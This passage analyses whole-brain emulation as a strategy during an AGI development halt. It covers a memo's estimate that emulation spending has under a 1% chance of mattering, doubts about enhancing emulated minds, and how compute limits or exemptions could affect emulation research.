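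The memo considers the second case and asks whether spending money on emulation now would help. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and early spending saves Δ months. The spending makes a difference only if the halt survives just long enough for the faster project to finish but not the slower one. The probability of that is about

hΔ × e^(−hT)

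which is greatest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 months, and the 0.3 months that the memo thinks $100 million would save, it comes to

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

So even with the most favourable timing, the money would have less than a 1% chance of changing the outcome. The memo also gives only about a 1% chance that the world agrees to such a halt and that emulations prove useful during it. The memo's 1% is a guess, but the calculation doesn't depend on it.

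The memo also argues that Mennen's plan to make an emulated person more intelligent would probably achieve little. Small chemical changes already alter personality, and a large increase in intelligence is a far bigger change. According to the memo, its effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changes to an artificial system whose design people control.

A halt might also stop emulation by accident. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 essay pointed out that limits on how much computing a project may use would restrict emulation long before they restricted other systems of similar ability. Byrnes agreed about emulations made without understanding the brain, which need the most computing. To prevent this, governments would have to exempt emulation, and Benson-Tilsen warns that emulation research under a halt would amount to covert research on AGI.

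An exemption for faithful copies of volunteers would be easier to defend than one for evolutionary search. A halt would exist to prevent what the search is meant to produce, a new and more capable general intelligence whose values nobody can predict. Regulators could allow copying and forbid selection, but anyone who obtained an emulation and enough chips could start selecting in secret.
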